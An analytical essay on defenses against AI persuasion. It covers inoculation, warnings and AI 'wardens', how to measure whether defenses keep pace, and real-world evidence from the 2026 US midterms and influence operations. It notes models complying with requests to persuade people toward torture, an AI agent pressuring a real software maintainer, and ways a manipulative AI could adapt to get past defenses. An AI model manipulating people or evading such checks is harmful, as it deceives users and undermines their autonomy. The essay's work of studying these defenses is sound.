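Inoculation applies the idea of phishing training to persuasion in general. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Modern versions use short texts, videos or games to teach people about named tactics, such as scapegoating or presenting only two options when there are more.

Many experiments have found that people are better at rejecting misinformation right after inoculation. Some pooled analyses of these experiments find that people became better at telling true from false, while others find that they mostly became more suspicious of everything. Suppose people reject 60% of false headlines and 20% of true ones. If inoculation raises the first figure to 75% and leaves the second unchanged, they have become better at telling true from false. If it also raises the second to 35%, they may only have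 become more suspicious.

The protection also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which texts and videos could remain effective for a month but games seemed to wear off sooner. Reminders of the lesson helped. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study in which the benefit of a 15-minute game disappeared within two months, but lasted at least three months when researchers kept testing people.

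Inoculation would work much better against adaptive attackers if learning about one tactic protected people from others. Research on phishing training gives some reason to doubt that it does. Hydari and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the training's benefits may not carry over to new cues and settings. If inoculation has the same limit, each new tactic requires a new lesson. An email provider can update its filter in hours, but a public education campaign takes months to reach people, and many of them will ignore it.

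AI persuasion poses a more basic problem for inoculation, because it often contains no trick to recognize. A lesson about scapegoating doesn't help people judge the dozens of factual claims an AI can fit into one conversation, or notice which facts are missing. If people learned to resist appeals to fear and guilt, a political persuader could probably drop those appeals and lose very little, since Akbulut and colleagues found that instructing a model to be manipulative gave it no detectable advantage on public policy.

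Inoculation may be more useful when the manipulator wants people to act. In the second experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with changes in their attitudes (0.85) but not with changes in their behavior (−0.16). Something other than information must have moved people to act. If it was a recognizable kind of pressure, inoculation could prepare people for it, but the experiment doesn't show that it was.

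Another approach is to teach people about the persuader's motives instead of its tactics, as Orchinik and Rand did with their general warning. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned the AI to use either facts or emotional appeals. The warning's effect did not vary significantly between these strategies or across the topics in their two experiments. This is weak evidence that such a warning can still work when the persuader changes tactics, although the AI didn't choose its tactics in response to the warning.

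### Whether persuaders could adapt in the defense experiments

Persuaders can adapt in two ways. Within a conversation, a chatbot can respond to a person's doubts, whatever caused them. Between conversations, a manipulator can learn what the defense is, see which attempts failed and change the plan. Experiments on defenses against AI persuaders have mostly allowed only the first kind.

| Experiment | Defense | What the persuader could adapt to |
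|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label | Nothing, because people read prewritten messages |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Disclosure of the chatbot's instructions | The person's replies |
| Orchinik and Rand | General warning | The person's replies |
| *LLM Wardens* | Private notes from a second AI | The person's replies |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Briefings and alerts | Very little, because the manipulation followed a script |

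A manipulator who knew about the general warning could have the chatbot first mention a few points for the other side to seem balanced. One who knew that many people used a warden could truthfully tell them that such tools often raise false alarms. Nobody knows how much of the measured protection would remain if attackers adapted in these ways. Some defenses fail even when attackers don't adapt. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered a shopping chatbot's success rate at promoting certain books by only 5.7 points, to 55.5%, and this drop may have been due to chance.

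The manipulative AI never saw the warden's private notes, so it couldn't tell whether the person had received a warning or lost interest. That should slow an attacker down, but the advantage would shrink if wardens became common. The researchers built theirs from an ordinary commercial model and published its instructions, so a manipulator could use a similar one to check messages before sending them.

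The developer of a popular warden could keep changing it and update every copy at once, as email providers do with spam filters. But the developer would find it harder than those providers do to learn what to change, because people report the spam they see but seldom notice that a persuader has misled them.

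## How to measure whether defense is falling behind

Most experiments on defenses against AI persuaders tested one defense against one persuader at a single point in time. To tell whether defenses are falling behind, researchers would have to repeat the same measurements as both persuaders and defenses improve.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish what an AI system could do from the safeguards around it, and call the overall balance between attack and defense unclear. For persuasion, five quantities would make it clearer:

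- **Raw effect:** the change in belief or behavior that a persuader causes in people with no added defense, compared with people who met no persuader.
- **Residual effect:** the change it still causes when a defense is in place, measured against the same comparison group.
- **Percentage protection:** the share of the raw effect that the defense removes, or 1 − residual effect / raw effect.
- **Loss of legitimate persuasion:** the share of an honest persuader's effect that the same defense removes.
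- **Slope of the residual effect:** how much the residual effect changes from one generation of persuaders to the next, given the defenses people have at the time.

Defense is falling behind if the residual effect, meaning the persuasion that remains after a defense is applied, is growing. This can happen even while the defense blocks a larger percentage of the raw effect. If the raw effect rises from 10 points to 20 and protection rises from 50% to 60%, the residual effect grows from 5 points to 8. Protection would have to reach 75% to keep it at 5.

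Measuring a defense's protection requires a comparison with people who met no persuader, which is easy to leave out. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book from an ordinary search page, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and 55.5% did when they also saw a warning and a label. The raw effect of the chatbot is therefore 38.8 points and the residual effect is 33.1, so the protection is 15%. Without the search-page comparison, the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% would suggest a protection of only 9%.

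One misleading substitute for these quantities is people's ability to recognize manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped participants identify emotional manipulation, but didn't help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Researchers can also measure trust in AI, which doesn't require adding an honest persuader to the experiment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that general trust in AI had fallen by the end of the study, both among people who used the defense and among people who didn't. Anyone who looked only at the first group might have blamed the defense for a loss of trust that mostly came from meeting a manipulative AI.

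### A worked example

The following calculation is only illustrative, because it combines results from different people, AI models and topics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI shifted British attitudes by 13.9 points. Orchinik and Rand found that brief warnings reduced attitude change among Americans by 48.1% on average. Together, these figures give a residual effect of

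13.9 × (1 − 0.481) = 7.2 points

The best laypeople from the persuasion tournament also achieved 7.2 points, but against people who had no warning. So AI would be about as persuasive to people given such a warning as a talented amateur is to people without one.

If the warning always removed 48.1% of the raw effect, an AI with 1 / 0.519 = 1.93 times the raw effect would cancel the warning's benefit. It would move unwarned people by 26.8 points and warned people by 13.9. Larger models alone are unlikely to reach that effect soon. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuasion rises 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and at that rate the models would need more than 100 million times as much. Better post-training could increase the effect much faster.

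But the warning might remove a fixed number of points instead of a fixed percentage. Orchinik and Rand found a reduction of 2.1 points when they pooled their results that way. The table compares the possibilities, including both ends of the plausible range for the percentage.

| What the warning removes | Residual effect if the raw effect is 13.9 | Residual effect if the raw effect is 26.8 |
|---|---|---|
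| 59.5% | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| 48.1% | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| 36.8% | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| 2.1 points | 11.8 | 24.7 |

In the last row, the warning has little effect against the stronger persuader. The percentage reduction didn't vary significantly between topics, although attitudes moved much more on some topics than on others. This is weak evidence that the percentage is fixed, but it comes from comparing topics, not persuaders.

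The 48.1% figure may also be too low. The AI argued against whatever view people started with, unless they started near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, so some of the measured change would probably have happened without persuasion. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real effect.

### Why one test cannot show a trend

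Suppose researchers tested three generations of persuaders against three generations of a defense and found these residual effects, in points (the figures are invented):

| | No defense | 2024 defense | 2025 defense | 2026 defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 persuader | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 persuader | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2026 persuader | 14 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

Defense is slowly falling behind. People who always have the newest defense face a residual effect of 4, 5 and 6 points in successive years, even though the percentage protection has risen from 50% to 57%. People who update a year late face 7 points in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Tests of only the 2026 persuader would miss this decline, because the residual effect falls from 11 points to 6 with newer defenses. If only the 2024 defense were tested, it would appear to be failing, as the effect rises from 4 points to 11.

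A single study in 2026 would probably produce only the 6 in the bottom corner, which is equally compatible with a rising, falling or flat trend.

When a test is repeated on newer models, a trend found at one company may not hold at another. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would try to persuade people to accept things like torture and human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35% of the time, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every request.

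Researchers can't easily find a trend by comparing separate studies either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found that results varied widely and that there were too few studies to identify the reasons reliably. Even Orchinik and Rand's two experiments are hard to compare, because they differed in their topics and ways of measuring attitudes as well as their models. The general warning removed 1.8 points in the first, which used GPT-4.1, and 3.2 points in the second, which used the newer Grok 4.5.

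### Which parts of the grid exist

No published experiment on people appears to cover several generations of both persuaders and defenses. *AI out-persuades expert humans* used the same method to compare six models, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which provides some of the measurements needed for persuasion without a defense. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested five models with and without a warning, but they were of roughly the same generation and their success rates didn't differ significantly, so the study can't show a trend across generations.

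The simulations in *LLM Wardens* come closer to a grid, testing three strengths of warden in each of seven model families. However, the adversary was always the strongest model in the family, so the results show how protection depends on the warden but not how it changes as persuaders improve. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) instead tested many persuaders on the same small model. Larger persuaders were more persuasive, but the listener had no defense.

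In computer security, *FORK* (2026) tested each of four versions of an attacker against each of five versions of a guardrail that protects AI agents. The first two updates to the guardrail cut the attackers' average success rate from 51% to 33%, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks. Most new attackers gained 2 to 5 points against the latest guardrail. No attacker was the best against every guardrail, so researchers should test a new defense against old attackers as well as new ones. These results come from the same tasks the researchers used for training and may not hold for other tasks.

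*CoDeL* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to let only one side adapt. It tested a defense for AI agents against hidden instructions (prompt injection):

| Who could adapt | Attackers' success rate at the start | Success rate later |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attackers | 27% | 66% |
| Only the defense | 40% | 5% after three rounds |
| Both | 29% | 3% after ten rounds |

The first two rows suggest opposite conclusions about which side is winning. When both sides adapted, the defense won, but it could learn from every attack, whereas people often never find out that they were manipulated.

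### What a sufficient study would involve

A study might test four generations of persuaders against four generations of defenses and against no defense, which makes 20 combinations. Repeating all 20 with an honest persuader would show how much the defenses also reduce legitimate persuasion. One more group would chat about something unrelated, to show how much attitudes change without persuasion.

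This would be expensive but feasible. If individual changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, each combination needs about 1,570 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between any two. Forty combinations would need about 63,000 people, fewer than the 76,977 in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. Paying them £12 an hour for 20-minute sessions would cost about £250,000.

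Running several rounds of adaptation would cost more. Between rounds, one team would study the defenses and the latest results to improve the persuaders, while another would study the persuaders and the same results to improve the defenses. Each new version would add a row or column to the grid, and the researchers would keep the old versions for comparison. Companies often withdraw old models, so the study would have to use openly released ones or get companies to agree to keep theirs available.

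The study should measure what people do as well as what they say they believe, since the most persuasive AI by one measure may not be the most persuasive by the other. It could also check whether people stand by their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. After the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point among those who had used the search page. Choices that people reverse after learning how they were influenced are probably a better sign of manipulation than changes of mind in general.

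Defenses are harder to test over months because the effects of persuasion shrink. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, an effect of only 1.9 points remained after a median of ten months. If a defense halved that effect, the difference would be less than 1 point, and detecting it would take more than four times as many people per combination as detecting a 2-point difference. Researchers might therefore follow up only a few combinations.

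The results should also cover the most susceptible people, not just the average. In the *LLM Wardens* simulations, the adversary's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the simulated target's personality. With a warden, it ranged from 9.9% to 16%, so the warden helped even the most easily persuaded personalities. But a study of 63,000 people would include only about six of the kind found once in 10,000, spread over 40 combinations. To learn about them, researchers would have to recruit people already known to be at risk, such as repeat fraud victims.

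### Obstacles

**Ethics.** To avoid causing real harm, Akbulut and colleagues used invented charities, investment funds and supplements, along with small bonuses. Nobody can ethically run the whole grid on people who are deciding whether to send their savings to a stranger. Testing adaptation is also a problem, because a team that improves persuaders by studying people's reactions is building a more manipulative AI. The UK AI Security Institute's policy prevents the release of most transcripts from *AI out-persuades expert humans*, partly because transcripts that show how much each person was persuaded could help train such a system.

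**Simulated people**, played by AI models, can stand in for the targets of manipulation cheaply and without anyone getting hurt. The 16,212 simulated conversations in *LLM Wardens* cost about $700, or roughly 4 cents each. But simulations are a poor measuring tool so far. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether six models could reproduce how 391 British people changed their views after reading Reddit comments. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones, but by less. All six models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them, which is a serious problem for using simulations to rank persuaders.

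Results also depend on how researchers simulate the target of persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary language model playing the target with one that explicitly tracks its beliefs. A naive persuader moved the ordinary model too easily, and switching targets changed which leading AI models ranked as the most persuasive.

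Simulations can also misrepresent how well a defense works and how a persuader behaves. In *LLM Wardens*, simulated targets were harder to manipulate than people and too quick to follow the warden's advice. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real ones. For now, simulations are most useful for choosing which combinations to test on people.

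The upper limit of a rating scale can make a defense look weaker than it is. Someone who rates her agreement with a claim at 80 out of 100 can move up by at most 20 points. Suppose an AI would move her 30 points if the scale had no limit, and a defense halves that to 15. Researchers will record 20 points without the defense and 15 with it, so they will estimate the protection at 25% instead of 50%. If a newer AI would move her 40 points, or 20 with the defense, they will record 20 points both times and conclude that the defense has stopped working.

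People who start near the end of the scale have little room to move, which may already affect some results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the proposal and 3.7 points among those who agreed more. The researchers think the second group's limited room may explain part of the difference. A study of the full grid could reduce the problem by choosing people who start far from the end of the scale.

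The grid shows only how well a persuader does with the people it reaches. It can't show how many people ignore the message, or whether manipulators respond to a defense by making more attempts or moving to an unprotected channel.

### What fraud statistics have that persuasion lacks

British banks have counted card fraud in the same way for years, so the trend is easy to see. The share of attempted fraud that succeeded fell from 39% in 2016 to 31% in 2025. The figures cover criminals who kept adapting and customers with real money to lose, including the most gullible. They also include failed attempts, which banks can count when they block a payment.

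Researchers who study persuasion have nothing similar. Even if people noticed and reported every manipulation, researchers would have no common unit for adding a changed vote to a refused vaccine. Nobody knows how many persuasive conversations take place, so researchers also can't calculate an equivalent of fraud per pound spent.

But fraud statistics don't show the raw effect, because no bank leaves a random group of customers unprotected to see how much they lose. An experiment can measure the raw and residual effects on the same day, so regular experiments could provide much of the data that persuasion lacks. Google DeepMind (2026) says it also bases its tests of its models for harmful manipulation on the evaluations in Akbulut and colleagues' study. If it repeated those evaluations on each new model, with and without a fixed set of defenses, and published the results, outsiders could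 calculate a slope within a few years.

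## AI persuasion and public adaptation outside the laboratory

Experiments measure how an AI affects people who have agreed to talk to it. If these effects carried over to public life, campaigns and governments would have good reason to exploit them, and the results should be visible. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that no such results are visible in politics or on social media.

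Tadepalli's main evidence is the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it for Republicans, and the Democrats won easily. A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

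He thinks the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion" because the AI can write long paragraphs and participants have already given it their attention and trust it by default. He adds that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This last point is doubtful, and much weaker than the one about attention, because paid participants sign up for the money and may have firm views on whatever policy comes up.

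Simon made a similar case in September, before the election. He points out that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Don't Panic Yet*, a longer paper he wrote with Sacha Altay, collects the evidence from earlier campaigns. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In their nine new experiments, the average effect was also zero. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and hardly changed what they did.

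If professional canvassers barely change votes in a general election, an AI that is twice as persuasive may barely change them either.

One covert experiment suggests that AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory once it has people's attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, describes how researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Its success at changing minds put it at the 98th percentile of users. When OpenAI had paid contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in a similar format, it reached only about the 78th. The two tests measured different things, but the model's performance clearly did not collapse outside the laboratory. Different posts also falsely claimed to be written by a rape victim,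 a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Everyone who posted on that forum had asked for counterarguments, so the experiment is compatible with Simon's view that reaching people is the hard part. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding a crowd's attention.

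### What the midterms could reveal

The midterms were a poor test of the kind of persuasion the experiments measured. Most of the AI spending that researchers could count went on advertisements, not conversations. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which four left-wing politicians in bronze armor plot inside a Trojan horse. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking the AI advertisements he saw were "so clearly fake", but he couldn't remember any of their details. Such advertisements show how voters respond to cheap synthetic video, but they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot can change someone's mind.

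They were also a small part of the campaign. The 2024 election cycle cost more than $15 billion, and $187 million would be just over 1% of that.

Election results are even weaker evidence of whether AI advertisements work. In the Texas Republican Senate primary, an AI-generated advertisement supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won. His campaign and its supporters then made several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and Paxton lost. Treating that loss as proof that AI advertisements fail would require treating the primary win as proof that they work.

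Tadepalli's comparison with the polls is better, because the polls already reflect how popular each party is, but it can detect only large effects. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 1 million of a state's 4 million voters, and 1.7% reply. If the chatbot changes the votes of 2% of those 17,000 people, it changes 340 votes, less than 0.01% of the state's total. No poll could detect a change that small, even though the chatbot is fairly persuasive with the people who reply.

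The campaign would need 2 million conversations to change the votes of 1% of the electorate, or 40,000 people. At the same reply rate, it would have to send about 118 million texts, or nearly 30 for every voter in the state. So effects may well have been too diffuse to detect, but if so, they were also too small to matter except in very close elections. If all 340 voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 680 votes, more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida in 2000.

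Another possibility is that AI persuasion works but campaigns have hardly tried it. Only a few used chatbots, perhaps badly. However, campaigns were not slow to adopt AI in general. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements was only about $50,000 in 2024. If chatbots had won many votes in early trials, some of the $187 million would probably have gone to them instead. Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told KPBS he expects the next round of advertisements to target individuals based on their online behavior, so the low use in 2026 may not last.

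### Influence operations that found an audience

Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five that had used its models scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

That evidence is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that spread much further. The Russian one ran a fake research center aimed at Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation attempt* reports that OpenAI rated it category 5 because politicians in several countries had apparently commented in public as a result. It was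 the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. The Iranian one invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets. It reached category 4, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

AI's writing does not seem to explain the Russian operation's success. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports. The Iranian operators relied on it more, using it to polish their articles and write to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, but OpenAI found little evidence of substantial engagement with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI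 bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

Both operations overcame the shortage of attention by using audiences that others had built. To reach readers, the Iranian operators had to convince only a few editors. This supports Simon's claim that reach is the bottleneck, but it also shows that a patient operator can gain reach by persuading a few people. A defense aimed at those editors could take little effort. In at least one case, a social media platform's settings showed that a supposedly Western journalist's accounts were based in Iran, which an editor could have checked in a minute.

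A high rating means that an operation's material spread widely, but it doesn't measure how many people believed it. The operators' own claims of success are also unreliable, because they sometimes asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, including ones they had nothing to do with.

During the midterms, foreign operations mostly failed to find an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mainly from within their own circles. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned in CNA that some interference may have gone unnoticed or been stopped quietly. OpenAI can also report only on operators it catches using its models, and it cannot detect those who run an openly released model on their own computers.

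### Conversations that outsiders cannot see

Researchers can count advertisements and planted articles because these are public, but nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot can do the same for what it tells users. Tadepalli limits his claim to politics and social media, so it leaves out most chatbot conversations.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the number of people using ChatGPT each week more than tripled in a year, and tens of millions of people use AI companions. The report says that as use has grown, researchers' concern has shifted from misleading content broadcast at scale to subtler manipulation, such as emotional exploitation and sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. It makes no strong claim about how much of this happens in practice. Some studies have found lasting effects, but the report calls for more research under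 realistic conditions, which it says ethical concerns make difficult.

In the state with 4 million voters, a campaign needed 118 million texts to get 2 million conversations. A popular chatbot doesn't have to seek people out, and it would have 2 million conversations if half the voters asked it about the election. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on the ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary.

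Political groups are studying language models' answers and how to influence them. The left-wing group Run for Something offers a platform that tracks how the models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions, and a right-wing center studies which sources the models cite. If groups can change the models' answers, they could affect voters without producing advertisements for researchers to count.

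So far, though, this is a reason for uncertainty, not evidence of an effect. Unlike the AI in the experiments, a chatbot answering a question about a candidate has usually not been told to argue for one side. Mainstream chatbots may even do some good. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in tests by the Brennan Center between February and August, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against false claims about elections.

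People's refusals usually go unrecorded too. One exception came in July 2026, when an AI agent in a UK AI Security Institute test pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

### Whether people are becoming warier

The public has not adapted to AI by avoiding it. In a survey described by Xinhua, only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five planned to use it. These answers can be consistent, since someone can trust a newspaper more than a chatbot and still believe most of what the chatbot says. A single survey also can't show whether trust is rising or falling.

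About 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. But this concern may do little to protect them. *Don't Panic Yet* notes that people consistently think others are more easily influenced by the media than they are themselves. Someone can therefore be alarmed about AI's effect on voters without worrying about her own conversations with it.

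Advertising offers a longer record of how the public responds to professional persuaders. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a meta-analysis of brand advertising from 1940 to 2004 that measured its elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. The short-term average was 0.12 and the median 0.05. Doubling a brand's advertising would therefore have raised its sales by about 9% at the average and 3.5% at the median. The elasticity also fell over the period, although advertisers had strong incentives to improve.

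The decline in advertising's effectiveness is mildly encouraging. Decades of effort by well-funded persuaders didn't make people steadily easier to influence. However, the decline may have happened because more advertisements were competing for the same attention, rather than because people became wiser. It was also slow, and advertising remained a large business throughout. The data end before social media, and no advertisement of that period could answer a customer's objections.

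Ignoring an advertisement or a call from an unknown number works no matter how skilled the persuader is. This defense is less useful against a chatbot that someone has opened to ask for advice.

Voters filtered out many of the AI advertisements of 2026 because they were recognizably AI-made, but that may not last. Jason Riley, a retired Navy pilot in Texas, told KPBS it helped that he could easily recognize much of the material as "AI slop". Steinhauser expects that by 2028 nobody will be able to tell what is AI-generated. Asking a chatbot won't solve the problem yet, since most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, but some of those laws don't require a disclaimer.

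### Discernment and blanket distrust

Greater suspicion helps people only if they are suspicious of the right things. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news.

Suppose someone reads 1,000 news stories, 50 of which are false. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects an extra 10% of both the true and the false stories, she avoids 5 more false stories but loses 95 more true ones. If believing a false story is as harmful as rejecting a true one, this general suspicion helps only when more than half of what she reads is false. AI could raise the false share above half in some channels, such as unsolicited messages from strangers, but in established news outlets it is far below half.

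General distrust also helps liars, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that he considers the slow erosion of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes. Election results wouldn't reveal that erosion. A society could therefore resist AI persuasion well by Tadepalli's measures and still be badly harmed by the distrust that makes it resistant.

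People do better when they judge sources by their record. Most people believed the news of Queen Elizabeth's death at once because many outlets they had found reliable reported it. Distrusting a particular source can be just as useful. Repeating a claim normally makes people more likely to believe it, but *Don't Panic Yet* cites research in which this effect disappeared when people didn't trust the source. Judging sources this way takes little effort and works even when a false claim is well written. It fails when a manipulator gets material into a source that people rightly trust, as the Iranian operators tried to do. Readers then depend on editors to find out who the contributors are.
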